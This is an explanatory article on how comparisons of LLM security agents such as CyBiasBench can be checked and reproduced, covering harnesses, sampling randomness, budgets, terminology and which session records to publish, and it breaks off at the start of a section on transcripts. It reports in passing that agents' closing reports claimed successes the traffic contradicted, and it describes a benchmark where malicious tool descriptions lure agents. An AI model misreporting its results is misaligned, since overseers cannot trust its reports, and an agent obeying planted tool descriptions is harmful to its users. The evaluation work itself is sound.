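# Reproducing comparisons between LLM agents from released session statistics and evaluation scripts

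## What is being compared, and what it means to reproduce it

An LLM agent is a large language model that uses tools to work on a task. It can run commands, read files or send requests to a website, over many steps and with little or no human help. Researchers compare agents by giving them the same tasks and publishing their scores. In computer security, the tasks often involve breaking into practice systems. Few outsiders can check the scores, because the full session recordings contain working attacks and researchers have good reason to withhold them.

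Lim, Ju and colleagues (2026) compared five agents in *CyBiasBench*, using 630 recorded runs against vulnerable web applications. They published statistics for each run, a cleaned table of requests and their scoring scripts, but withheld the raw traffic. How much an outside reader can verify from such a release depends on exactly what the study compared and which part of the result the reader doubts.

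### Agents and sessions

Traditional AI used the word "agent" for anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, treat the modern sense as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent when its environment and goals are more complex, when it needs less supervision, and when the model itself directs more of the flow of work. A simpler definition is more useful for measurement. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, define an agent as a model plus the software around it. This software, called the harness, gives the model its prompts, runs the commands it writes and determines when the run ends.

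An agent's score depends heavily on its harness. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one model, Devstral-2, on the same 500 programming tasks in two harnesses with the same sampling setting. It solved 63.8% of them in one and 35.4% in the other. In CyBiasBench, "Claude" means Claude Opus 4.5 working inside Anthropic's command-line tool Claude Code, so its score reflects both the model and the harness. Since each of the five models ran in a different harness, the study cannot separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

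A session is one run of one agent against one target under one prompt. In CyBiasBench, the initial prompt contains the target's address, a statement that the test is authorised, and instructions to use its own judgment and work systematically. The model answers with text and usually a command. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which produces the next command. This loop repeats while a proxy between the agent and the target records the web traffic. The agent's instructions are to write a report and stop when it judges the assessment sufficiently complete.

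Scoring comes afterwards and ignores the agent's closing report. Lim and colleagues exclude these reports because they routinely diverge from the traffic, for instance by claiming a success where the server had returned an error. Instead, one script sorts each recorded request into one of ten attack families (classes of web attack such as SQL injection or file upload) or sets it aside, mostly as ordinary browsing. A second script marks each attempt as a success or a failure based on the target's behaviour.

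Other cyber studies count attempts differently from CyBiasBench, where an attempt is a single web request and one session may hold many. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) covers six models on 240 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to find a hidden string. In that study, an attempt is a whole run at a challenge, and a run that costs more than $3 in model fees counts as failed. A 30% success rate would therefore mean quite different things in the two studies.

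### Why two sessions of the same agent differ

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the likeliest token. Runs aren't repeatable in practice even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the likeliest token, because servers split the arithmetic across processors and batch requests together. This changes the rounding slightly, which is enough to flip a close choice between two tokens. Tools and targets also add variation, for example through timing.

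Small differences then grow, because everything the model writes becomes part of its input at the next step. Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated runs token by token and found that they usually diverge early, often within the first few percent of the text, and then follow different solution strategies. They ran twelve configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. One configuration at temperature 0 ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

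Those figures are averages over 500 tasks, which hide most of the variation. For one agent in the same study, the chance of at least one success in five tries at a task was 52.9%, and the chance of five successes was 15.5%. The difference, about 37%, is the chance that five tries at the same task included both successes and failures.

These were programming tasks, so the numbers should not be applied to break-in exercises. The same mechanism is at work there, though, and long sessions may well be worse. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that success on a single attempt and consistency over repeated attempts diverge as tasks get longer. CyBiasBench has three repetitions of each combination of agent, target and prompt, which is more than the single run that Bjarnason and colleagues found to be standard, but still few.

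### The running case: CyBiasBench

Lim and colleagues tested whether each agent keeps returning to certain kinds of attack whatever the prompt. They used three targets: Juice Shop, a practice web shop with deliberate flaws; MLflow, a real tool for managing machine-learning work, in an old version with known vulnerabilities; and Vuln-Shop, an application built for the purpose.

In the free-choice part of the study, the agent picks its own attacks. The prompt either lists the attack families or doesn't, and it calls for either a log of every action or only a summary table, which gives four prompt conditions. Five agents, three targets, four prompt conditions and three repetitions make 180 sessions. In the other part, the prompt names one attack family for the agent to prioritise. Five agents, ten attack families, three targets and three repetitions make 450 sessions.

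Two measures describe how an agent spreads its effort. The selection rate of an attack family is its share of the attempts: if 20 of 80 attempts are SQL injection, the selection rate for SQL injection is 25%. Entropy condenses all ten shares into one number for how evenly the attempts are spread. With $p_i$ as the share of attack family $i$,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

It is 0 when every attempt falls into one attack family, 1 when the attempts split equally between two, and about 3.32 when they split equally among all ten. A session's attack success rate (ASR) is its successful attempts divided by its classified attempts, leaving out the requests that the script set aside. The averages over each agent's 36 free-choice sessions are as follows.

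| Agent | Harness | Model | Mean entropy | Mean session ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.607 | 0.324 |
| Kimi | Kimi CLI | Kimi K2.5 | 2.376 | 0.257 |
| GLM | OpenCode | GLM-5.1 | 2.202 | 0.302 |
| Codex | Codex CLI | GPT-5.2-Codex | 1.652 | 0.213 |
| Gemini | Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.122 | 0.317 |

Claude and Gemini succeed about equally often, but Claude's entropy corresponds to an even spread over roughly six attack families and Gemini's to about two. This illustrates the first main claim, that how agents spread their attempts distinguishes them better than how often they succeed. Across the five agents, the highest mean entropy is about 2.3 times the lowest, while the highest mean ASR is about 1.5 times the lowest.

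Their second claim concerns steering, in which the prompt names an attack family. They define compliance as the share of a session's attempts that go to that family. It averages 64% for Codex and 24% for Gemini. To see what predicts compliance, they group the steered sessions into 50 cells, one for each pair of agent and requested attack family, and compare each cell with the same agent's free-choice behaviour. Compliance follows earlier preference, with a rank correlation of +0.529 (+1 means the cells rank in the same order on both measures, and 0 means no relation). It does not follow earlier success, for which the correlation is −0.248 and not statistically significant. Lim and colleagues call this pattern "bias momentum". The correlation with preference is moderate, and the 50 cells come from only five agents, so they carry less information than 50 independent observations would.

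The paper calls these groups "agent–family cells", where "family" means a family of attacks. The study does not compare one line of models, such as the Claude models, with another.

The evidence that the habits belong to the agents themselves is weaker than the headline suggests. Lim and colleagues measure the distance between two allocation patterns on a scale where 0 means identical. Agents lie 0.054 apart on average, and changing the prompt moves an agent 0.038 from its own usual pattern, so the agent matters somewhat more than the wording. On Juice Shop alone, the prompt matters more, with a distance of 0.083 between prompts and 0.038 between agents. Changing the target moves a single agent by 0.217 on average, far more than either. Lim and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to behaviour on a given target. Repeating the study on other applications would therefore probably produce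 different patterns, even if the original results are correct.

### Three ways to check a result

A reader who doubts the figure of 0.317 for Gemini's success can check it by re-analysis, which means recomputing the results from the released labels. This checks for averaging errors and for sessions dropped without mention. FORRT's *Execution of Reproductions*, a draft handbook chapter from a network that promotes open research, requires the original data and treats the analysis code as an ideal extra. For agent comparisons the code is closer to a necessity, because so much depends on what counts as an attempt. Re-analysis of the CyBiasBench files takes about a minute on an ordinary computer. A match establishes that the published figure follows from the released labels. The reader can also average in another way and see whether the ranking of agents changes. But re-analysis doesn't test the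 labels themselves, so if the scripts counted harmless page loads as successful attacks, it will return the same wrong number.

Readers who doubt the labels need to re-score the sessions, which means labelling the original recordings again with the authors' scripts, with different ones or by hand. Re-scoring can reveal misclassified requests and false successes, and it shows how much a finding depends on one particular set of rules. It requires the raw capture, which is the complete record of the traffic. The CyBiasBench classifier reads the headers and bodies of requests and responses, but Lim and colleagues remove those before release. Outsiders therefore have the scoring program but not its input, and they can inspect individual labels only through what the cleaned table retains.

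Neither check tests whether a finding holds beyond the 630 recorded sessions, which may have been a lucky or unlucky draw. Testing that requires re-running the study to produce new sessions, which takes the prompts, the harnesses, the targets, access to the models and money. Lim and colleagues estimate about ten minutes for one session, and weeks plus several thousand US dollars for all 630. Re-running is also the hardest of the three to interpret. A different result may come from chance, from a changed model or harness, or from a mistake in the original. Matching results can also mislead if the new sessions are scored with the old scripts, because any error in those scripts would affect both sets of results.

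CyBiasBench labels two of these checks, R1 for re-analysis and R3 for re-running, and expects reviewers to do R1 and a single session of R3. It does not describe an R2. Re-scoring would fit the gap, but the paper does not say that R2 was meant for it.

### Reproduction and replication

For science in general, the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies of the same question that each collected their own data. The National Academies expect a reproduction to match the original almost bit for bit in many cases, while a replication can succeed to a degree. They use a third term, generalizability, for results that hold in other contexts or populations, which for CyBiasBench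 would include other targets.

Under these definitions, re-analysis and re-scoring with the original classifier are reproduction, while re-running is replication. Re-scoring with a new classifier fits neither term well because it applies a new method to old data.

However, usage is sometimes contradictory. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces "reproducible research" to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, whose group at Stanford wanted colleagues to be able to rebuild a paper's figures with a single command. Epidemiologists later reserved "replication" for independent studies with new data. A 2009 machine learning workshop paper swapped the two terms' meanings, and others followed. Some fields, such as political science, use one word for both.

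The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, adopted the swapped meanings in 2016. It reversed them four years later, as ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains, to match other sciences. Even now the match is imperfect. The National Academies ask whether the data are new, while ACM asks whether the second team used the original authors' artifacts, meaning their software, scripts and data. Read literally, the definitions give this:

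| Check | National Academies | ACM since 2020 | ACM 2016–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analysis of the released labels | reproduced | reproduced | replicated |
| Re-scoring with the authors' classifier | reproduced | reproduced | replicated |
| Re-running with the authors' set-up | replicated | reproduced | replicated |
| New sessions with an independently built set-up | replicated | replicated | reproduced |

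The third row causes the most trouble for agent studies. Under ACM's current wording, "reproducing" CyBiasBench could mean a minute of computation or weeks of new sessions. The only remedy Barba sees is for each author to define the terms, and an author comparing agents has to state at least whether anyone ran the agents again.

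## Fixing and documenting the conditions of the comparison

Another team can run the agents again only if the first team recorded how it ran them. Much of that information is hard to recover later, because providers replace models, command-line tools update themselves, and nobody may have written down the spending limits. The first team therefore needs to choose and record the conditions before the first session.

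In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe spending an afternoon trying to decide which of two scores to cite, and failing because records were missing. The scores came from two reports and were about ten points apart for nominally the same model on the same programming benchmark. The reports had used different harnesses. One was the benchmark's official harness, but its version label had since changed, which made the exact version hard to identify.

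### Model, harness or both

The conditions to hold equal depend on what the comparison should explain. Since CyBiasBench gives each model a different harness, Gemini's narrow choice of attacks could come from the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the instructions and tools in Gemini CLI, or from their interaction. More sessions wouldn't help, because every new Gemini session would use the same model and harness. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace the resistance to steering to training, prompting or the execution environment. A reader choosing between finished products can still use the comparison, but it doesn't support conclusions about the models alone.

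Separating the effects of the model and the harness requires holding one of them fixed. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran GPT-5 in three general coding harnesses: Codex, OpenCode and Pi. The tasks were the 104 web challenges of the XBOW benchmark, each of which hides a string that the agent can obtain only by breaking in. Each harness went through the full set twice, with the same reasoning setting, Linux environment and limit of $0.75 per challenge.

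| Harness | Version | Solved, first pass | Solved, second pass | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.142.5 | 70 | 70 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 1.17.7 | 57 | 54 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 8.1.2 | 58 | 46 | $12.00 |

To test whether the first-pass differences could be chance, Dhakal and colleagues used the McNemar test, which suits two agents that attempt the same tasks. It ignores every challenge that both agents solved or both failed, since those carry no information about which agent is better. Suppose Codex alone solved $b$ of the remaining challenges and OpenCode alone solved $c$. If the harness made no difference, each of these challenges would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. With $n=b+c$ and $c$ as the smaller count, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

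$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n}.$$

The p-value for Codex against OpenCode is 0.015, which fits a split of 19 to 6. For Codex against Pi it is 0.023, which fits 18 to 6. The pairing matters because a test that treated 70 out of 104 and 57 out of 104 as separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.06.

The evidence is good but not overwhelming. Three harnesses allow three pairwise comparisons, and strictly correcting for this by multiplying the p-values by three gives about 0.04 and 0.07. But Codex led by even more in the second pass, by 16 and 24 challenges. The result may also be specific to the model, since OpenAI makes both Codex and GPT-5, which Dhakal and colleagues note could favour Codex over the other two harnesses.

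Codex also spent more than twice as much as either OpenCode or Pi. All three had the same limit, but OpenCode and Pi stopped earlier. Their failed attempts cost about $0.17 on average, against $0.51 for Codex. Two passes of OpenCode cost $23.86 in total and solved 67 challenges at least once, while one pass of Codex cost $27.71 and solved 70. Much of Codex's lead therefore seems to come from persistence. This may count as a merit of the harness or as unequal effort, depending on the question being asked, and readers can decide only if the authors publish the costs.

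Dhakal and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping Codex and changing the model. The average score rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. The spending limit also rose, from $0.75 to $1.50 and $5.00, so the change of model may not explain the whole increase.

To fully separate the effects of model and harness, CyBiasBench would have to run all five models in all five harnesses, which makes 25 pairs and five times as many sessions. A smaller design would add one harness shared by all the models. OpenCode is a candidate, since it runs GLM in CyBiasBench and Dhakal and colleagues used it to run GPT-5. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were still narrow in OpenCode, the cause would more likely be the model than the harness.

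### Settings inside the agent

A model's name may not identify the version tested, because providers of commercial models use aliases that can point to a new version without notice. Two studies that name the same alias may therefore have tested different models. A dated snapshot name avoids this where the provider offers one. In CyBiasBench, only Claude's model identifier includes a date (claude-opus-4-5-20251101). For the other four models, the session dates would be the best substitute, because a reader could compare them with the provider's announcements. An exact name is worth recording even if the provider later withdraws the model.

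Harness versions also change quickly. CyBiasBench used Codex version 0.104.0, while the GPT-5 study used version 0.142.5. An update can change the built-in instructions, the tools or the way the harness shortens a long conversation, and a harness that updates itself can change them halfway through a study. Lim and colleagues prevented this by having the set-up install a fixed version of each of the five harnesses.

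In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), several governments' institutes jointly tested how much the remaining settings matter. For the cyber part, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, anonymised as Model E and Model F, on two capture-the-flag benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and the easier Intercode (79 tasks). The shared baseline was a temperature of 0.7, ten samples per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running shell commands and Python. The institutes then changed one setting at a time, varying the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, raising the token limit to 5 million, trying two prompt variants, or removing either the shell or the Python tool.

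In a statistical model of all these runs, the choice of benchmark affected success most. Of the settings, only temperature had a clear effect, and only on Model E, whose average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and the highest temperature. The report's list of key findings names Model F as the one that declined, as does the short summary in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, but the report's detailed results consistently indicate that it was Model E.

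Seah and colleagues suggest that the models differed because Model F's settings also excluded unlikely tokens (top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 64), while Model E's did not. The same temperature therefore allowed more randomness in Model E than in Model F, and a record that lists only the temperature would omit this difference.

More detailed prompts did not help. Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode attempts with the baseline prompt and about 62% to 63% with the two variants, although the effect of prompts was not statistically significant. Dhakal and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Codex, which solved 70 challenges in each of two passes with the default prompt. It solved 64 and 58 with one version of added security instructions and 60 and 68 with another, and both versions cost more. Some of this difference may be chance, since each prompt had only two passes. But if researchers rewrite the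 prompt for one agent until it works well and leave the others alone, the result partly reflects that extra effort. The record should include the full prompt, including the system prompt that the harness adds, or at least a harness version from which others can recover it.

Tools can affect token use more than success. When the institutes removed the Python tool, both models found simple workarounds, such as starting Python from the shell, and success fell only slightly. But token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. If only one agent in a comparison has a particular tool, the difference may distort the comparison of token use even when it barely affects the scores.

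Even the order in which an agent's tools are listed can affect the results. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) studies a benchmark of attacks in which a malicious tool's description tries to make the agent use it. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent does so. The benchmark's code passes the tools through a Python data structure whose order depends on a random hash seed, which most researchers never set. Changing only this seed changed up to 17% of an agent's individual outcomes, though the overall rate moved by at most 5 percentage points because many changes cancelled out. Sorting the tools in alphabetical rather than reverse alphabetical order raised the rate by up to 19 percentage points, because the malicious tools' names put them first.

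Pinning the hash seed makes a run repeatable but does not remove the influence of the order. Similarly, CyBiasBench's guided prompts always list the attack families in the same order, beginning with SQL injection. A few sessions with a shuffled list would show whether the order affects what the agents try.

UK AISI recommends short trial runs to find the best settings for each model. This conflicts with giving every agent the same settings, though both policies are defensible. Using the same settings may handicap a model that works better at another temperature. With individual settings, the results come closer to what each agent can do, but they favour the agent that received the most tuning. A reasonable compromise is to give every agent the same number of trial runs, on tasks outside the study, and to record what changed as a result.

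### Stopping rules and budgets

CyBiasBench lets each agent decide when to stop and states no common token limit. Tokens used per successful attack ranged from about 85,000 for GLM to about 791,000 for Gemini.

An open-ended stopping rule also affects the measure of how widely an agent spreads its attacks. An agent that makes only three attempts cannot reach an entropy above 1.58 ($\log_2 3$), so an agent that stops early may look narrower than it is. Fixing the number of attempts, or comparing only the first attempts of each session, would avoid this.

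A larger token budget can directly raise a score that measures progress through a task. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* evaluates seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. Performance rose log-linearly with the token budget, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and UK AISI observed no plateau. Two equally capable agents could therefore receive clearly different scores if one had a larger budget. UK AISI avoids this by comparing model generations at a fixed budget. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in a 32-step attack on a corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

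In the joint exercise, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced hardly any new successes, and returns had already diminished before 1 million. Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it had mostly been repeating itself. This is compatible with the corporate network result, because the corporate network rewards partial progress through a long attack, while a capture-the-flag task is either solved or not. The right token limit therefore depends on the task, and perhaps on the model, since newer models may make better use of a long session.

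A pilot with a generous limit can help researchers choose the limit for the comparison. They record how many tokens each success took, then count how many successes would have fit within smaller limits. Seah and colleagues used this method to simulate limits from 10,000 to 5 million tokens. Dhakal and colleagues did the same with a dollar limit and found that GPT-5.5 would still have solved 89 of the 104 challenges within $0.75, so its higher limit explains little of its lead over GPT-5. The method is approximate, because an agent might behave differently if the smaller limit were enforced.

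The unit of the budget also affects the comparison, because a dollar limit gives a more expensive model fewer tokens, while a token limit lets it cost more. A dollar limit also depends on the prices in the software that enforces it. For GPT-5.2, Dhakal and colleagues enforced the limit with a placeholder price and recalculated the costs later, so the actual limit on those runs was not exactly the stated $1.50.

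Some harnesses have built-in limits. Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, ran one model in five harnesses on 33 Cybench tasks, with the same time limit for each task. Claude Code and Codex solved 15 each, Mistral Vibe and a small harness called GCAI solved 10 each, and CAI solved 7. But CAI stops after 100 turns or $10, and GCAI after 300 turns. CAI's low score may reflect its design or its limits, and readers can't tell which from this experiment. CAI's reported costs average $22 per task, which is hard to reconcile with a $10 limit. Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, which developed the model and CAI, so an independent replication would be useful.

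### Targets, network access and repetitions

An update to the target can remove a weakness that earlier agents exploited, which would make later agents look worse. Lim and colleagues therefore specify Juice Shop 19.1.1, MLflow 2.9.2, and Vuln-Shop with its defences set to the lowest of three levels.

Most such targets run in containers, which package a program with everything it needs. A container image usually has a tag, such as "latest", that its publisher can later attach to different contents. The image's digest is a safer identifier because it is a hash of the contents and changes whenever they do, provided that somebody keeps the image. The agents' own containers also need digests. In CyBiasBench, the security tools come from a Linux release that changes continually, so only the image digest identifies the combination of tools that the agents used.

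Reports should also document any repairs to the targets. Dhakal and colleagues had to fix about 40 of the 104 XBOW targets before they could run the whole set. They published the changes, but their targets now differ from those used for other papers' XBOW scores.

An agent with access to the whole internet may find published solutions to a public benchmark or interact with systems outside the test, but restricting access too much can make some tasks harder or impossible. In the joint exercise, both models failed one Intercode task in all ten attempts. A transcript shows an agent failing to download a file that opened normally in a browser. In another task, the prompt gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

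Seah and colleagues searched the transcripts for phrases indicating such faults. They found these phrases in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The search was crude, since a word like "timeout" can also appear for harmless reasons, and stronger agents might have found a way around the faults. But the gap between the models means one cannot assume that faults affect all agents equally. Before the main study, somebody should confirm that every task is solvable with the exact network rules and tools that the agents will have.

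The fewer times a comparison is repeated, the more of the difference between agents could be luck. Pi solved 58 challenges in one pass and 46 in the next under the same conditions, so a single pass could have placed it ahead of OpenCode or well behind. In the joint exercise, Model F made ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, and on 45 of them it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Five attempts may be a sensible starting point for similar tasks, but more attempts cannot make up for having too few tasks.

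The order of the sessions also matters. Dhakal and colleagues ran their three GPT models one after the other and note that they didn't randomise the order. If a provider or network changes something during such a study, the change affects only one agent. Alternating between agents spreads the effect across all of them.

### What benchmark papers disclose

After examining the two conflicting scores, Moghadasi and Ghaderi checked how much of this information twelve well-known benchmark papers provide. Eight of the papers introduced benchmarks for agents and four introduced static tests, in which a model answers questions or writes code without acting in an environment. The two researchers scored each paper on five items: the identity of the benchmark, the harness, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. An item received 1 if the paper or its repository disclosed it fully,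 0.5 if partly, and 0 if not at all.

The mean was 0.38 for the agent papers and 0.66 for the static ones. None of the eight agent papers gave a digest for its container or reported what it cost to run the models. The harness category, which does not apply to static tests, raises the agent papers' mean. They average 0.44 on it in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's table, and without it their mean would drop to 0.36. Moghadasi and Ghaderi incorrectly say that the category lowers the mean.

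In this small pilot, a single auditor scored each paper in one pass. For two of the agent papers, the auditor used only the abstract and the repository because the web version of the full text failed to load. Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that a second auditor might change two or three scores. Three changes of half a point would move the agent mean by about 0.04, so the gap between the groups would remain. However, twelve hand-picked papers cannot represent the whole field. A low score means that a reader would struggle to repeat the experiment, not that the experiment was bad.

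They also propose that the harness write a small file with these details at the end of every run. The file is more reliable than a form filled in from memory because it records the settings that actually applied. The planned conditions still need a separate sheet so that readers can see where a run departed from the plan.

### A completed conditions sheet

The sheet below uses the paper by Lim and colleagues to describe the 36 free-choice Codex sessions in CyBiasBench. The repository may contain some of the details marked "not stated".

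| Condition | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit of comparison | The pair of model and harness |
| Model | gpt-5.2-codex, a name without a date |
| Dates of the sessions | Not stated |
| Temperature, other sampling settings, reasoning effort | Not stated |
| Harness | Codex CLI 0.104.0 |
| Task prompt | Four versions, all printed in full |
| Harness's own system prompt | Not printed |
| Tools | The same Linux security tools for every agent; main versions listed |
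| Order of attack families in the prompt | Fixed in the guided prompts; no list in the others |
| Agent's container | Identified by an image digest, which the paper does not print |
| Stopping rule | The agent judges the assessment sufficiently complete |
| Token, cost and time limits | Not stated |
| Targets | Juice Shop 19.1.1; MLflow 2.9.2; Vuln-Shop, security level v1 |
| Network | Isolated; each target accepts traffic only from the agent's container and the recording proxy |
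| Agent's access to other websites | Forbidden by the prompt; technical restriction not stated |
| Repetitions | Three for each combination of target and prompt |
| Order of the sessions | Not stated |
| Treatment of crashed sessions | Not stated |
| Tokens used | Recorded for each session |

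## Which records of a session to keep and publish

A conditions sheet describes how researchers set up a session. To check the results, readers also need a record of what the agent did, which researchers can publish at four levels of detail. In CyBiasBench, scripts turn the raw capture into a request-level trace with one row per request, then condense each session's rows into a session record, a single row of counts and rates. The published tables average these records for each agent. Every step makes the data smaller and easier to share but removes information that readers can't reconstruct. Lim and colleagues released everything except the raw capture.

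### The four layers in CyBiasBench

A reader who has only the published averages can do little more than compare them. Gemini's mean session ASR of 0.317 could come from 36 sessions with success rates near 0.3, or from a few nearly perfect sessions and many failures. The average would be much more trustworthy in the first case, but the reader can't tell which case it is.

The two files beneath the tables have these fields, according to the paper's schemas:

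| | Session record | Request-level trace |
|---|---|---|
| One row for each | session | request |
| Identification | `record_id`, `agent`, `target`, `condition`, `requested_family` | `record_id`, `agent`, `target`, `scenario`, `request_index` |
| What the agent did | `attack_total`, `entropy`, `most_selected_family`, `selection_cr1`, `requested_family_attempts`, `compliance` | `req_method`, `req_path`, `attack_family`, `matched_rules`, `capec_id`, `cwe_id` |
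| Outcome | `attack_success`, `session_asr`, `requested_family_successes`, `requested_family_asr` | `resp_status_code`, `success`, `success_evidence` |
| Cost | `total_tokens` | none |

`selection_cr1` is the share of a session's attempts that went to its most common attack family. It averages 0.32 for Claude and 0.67 for Gemini. `condition` records the prompt condition, which is missing from the trace, so comparing individual requests across prompt conditions requires joining the two files on `record_id`.

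With session records, a reader can recompute each agent's mean ASR, entropy and compliance, and test whether agents differ on these measures. Such tests need only the agent's name and one number per session. A reader can also look for new patterns, such as whether an agent succeeds more in sessions where it spreads its attempts more evenly. Lim and colleagues found this only for Codex, with a rank correlation of +0.426 (p = 0.010), which is borderline after allowing for tests on five agents.

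Tokens per success is also calculated from this layer. It has to be an agent's total tokens across all sessions divided by its total successes, because the ratio is undefined for a session with no success.

But session records show how unevenly an agent spread its attempts without showing where most of them went. Suppose one session has six SQL injection attempts and four cross-site scripting attempts, and another has six SQL injection attempts and four file uploads. Both have an entropy of 0.971, the same most common attack family and the same `selection_cr1` of 0.6. Their allocations still differ, which the Jensen–Shannon divergence picks up. This is the distance that Lim and colleagues use to compare agents, prompts and targets. For two allocations $p$ and $q$ with midpoint $m_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_i+q_i)$, it is

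$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

SQL injection adds nothing to the divergence because its share is the same in both sessions. The other two attack families add 0.2 each, so the divergence is 0.4 on a scale from 0 (identical allocations) to 1 (no overlap). The two session records don't contain enough information to compute this value.

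The same gap affects some of the study's main evidence. Lim and colleagues tested whether the distance between agents could be due to chance by shuffling the agents' names among the 15 sessions that shared a target and a prompt. The average distance never exceeded 0.038 in 5,000 shuffles, compared with 0.054 in the real data. Repeating this test requires every session's full allocation. Recomputing the correlation between earlier preference and compliance also requires the full allocations, because it uses a selection rate for each attack family.

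Lim and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess the agent from a session's ten selection rates. It was right for 65% of sessions, against 20% for random guessing, and most often confused Kimi and Claude. They tested it on each session after training it on all the others, so the training data usually included two more sessions with the same agent, target and prompt. This probably made the task easier. A reader with the trace could train the classifier on two targets and test it on the third. I expect its accuracy would then be below 65%, because the allocations depend strongly on the target.

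It isn't entirely clear which of these analyses need the trace. The paper's schema for session records lists no counts per attack family, but its description of the scoring pipeline includes them in the released records. If the counts are there, session records are enough for the divergences, the shuffling test, the correlation and the classifier. The paper also calls the session's success rate `trad_asr` in one appendix and `session_asr` in the schema, and it reports the average number of attack families tried per session, which has no field in the schema. When writing a script for these files, it is safer to take the column names from the files than from the paper.

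### Order, content and time

Counts per attack family would still not show what an agent does after a failure. For example, two agents might each fail four times, twice with SQL injection and twice with cross-site scripting. If one agent tries the same family twice before moving to the other, it switches families after only one of its first three failures, while an agent that alternates switches after all three. Their counts are identical, so only the order of the requests distinguishes them.

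Lim and colleagues used the order of attempts to measure how often an agent's next attempt belonged to a different attack family. Gemini switched after 42% of failures and 60% of successes, so it was more likely to stay with the same family after a failure than after a success. GLM showed the same pattern more weakly (49% and 59%). For Claude, Codex and Kimi, the two rates were almost equal, which suggests that failure had little influence on their choice of attack family.

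Gemini tried the same attack family on the same endpoint again after 34% of its failures, compared with 9% for Codex. Gemini may have been stuck, or it may have been sensibly refining an attack. Readers can tell which from the trace only where the change appears in the URL, because the trace includes query strings but not request bodies.

Missing request bodies also limit how well a reader can check the labels. The trace lists the classifier rules that each request matched, so a reader can find every label that depended on a doubtful rule and see how much the results change without that rule. This helps more with false alarms than with missed attacks, because if the evidence of an attack was in a request's body or headers, the trace may show only an ordinary page visit. File uploads are one example, since the classifier examines the uploaded content.

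Lim and colleagues also removed all times. They suggest using the ordinary browsing rows to study session length and request rate, but without times a reader can only count requests, not calculate how many the agent sent per minute.

The table below gives the lowest layer sufficient for each result. "Counts" means attempts and successes per attack family, if the session records contain them.

| Result | Lowest sufficient layer |
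|---|---|
| Ratio of the highest to the lowest mean entropy | Published table |
| Mean session ASR; pooled ASR | Session record |
| Mean entropy; share of the most common attack family | Session record |
| Tests of whether agents differ in ASR or entropy | Session record |
| Compliance; change in ASR under steering | Session record |
| Tokens per success | Session record |
| Selection rate and ASR for each attack family in free choice | Session record with counts, otherwise trace |
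| Correlation between earlier preference and compliance | Session record with counts, otherwise trace |
| Divergence between agents, prompts or targets | Session record with counts, otherwise trace |
| Identifying the agent from its allocation | Session record with counts, otherwise trace |
| Switching and retrying after a failure | Request-level trace |
| Effect of removing one classifier rule | Request-level trace, approximately |
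| New labels or new verdicts on success | Raw capture |
| Requests per minute | Raw capture |
| Refusals and reasons for stopping | Transcript of the agent's conversation |

The last row requires a saved transcript, meaning the prompts, the model's messages, its tool calls and their output. A proxy records what an agent sent to the target, but not what the model wrote to its harness. If an agent refused to take part, the traffic would show few or no requests, much as it would after a crash, so researchers need the transcript to tell the two apart.

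### What pass rates hid in 6,390 transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute reviewed its own transcripts to check whether its headline scores were sound. It had run nine models from two developers, anonymised as A and B, on 71 private capture-the-flag tasks, with ten attempts per task. The headline score was the share of tasks a model solved at least once, and each developer's newest model reached 55%.

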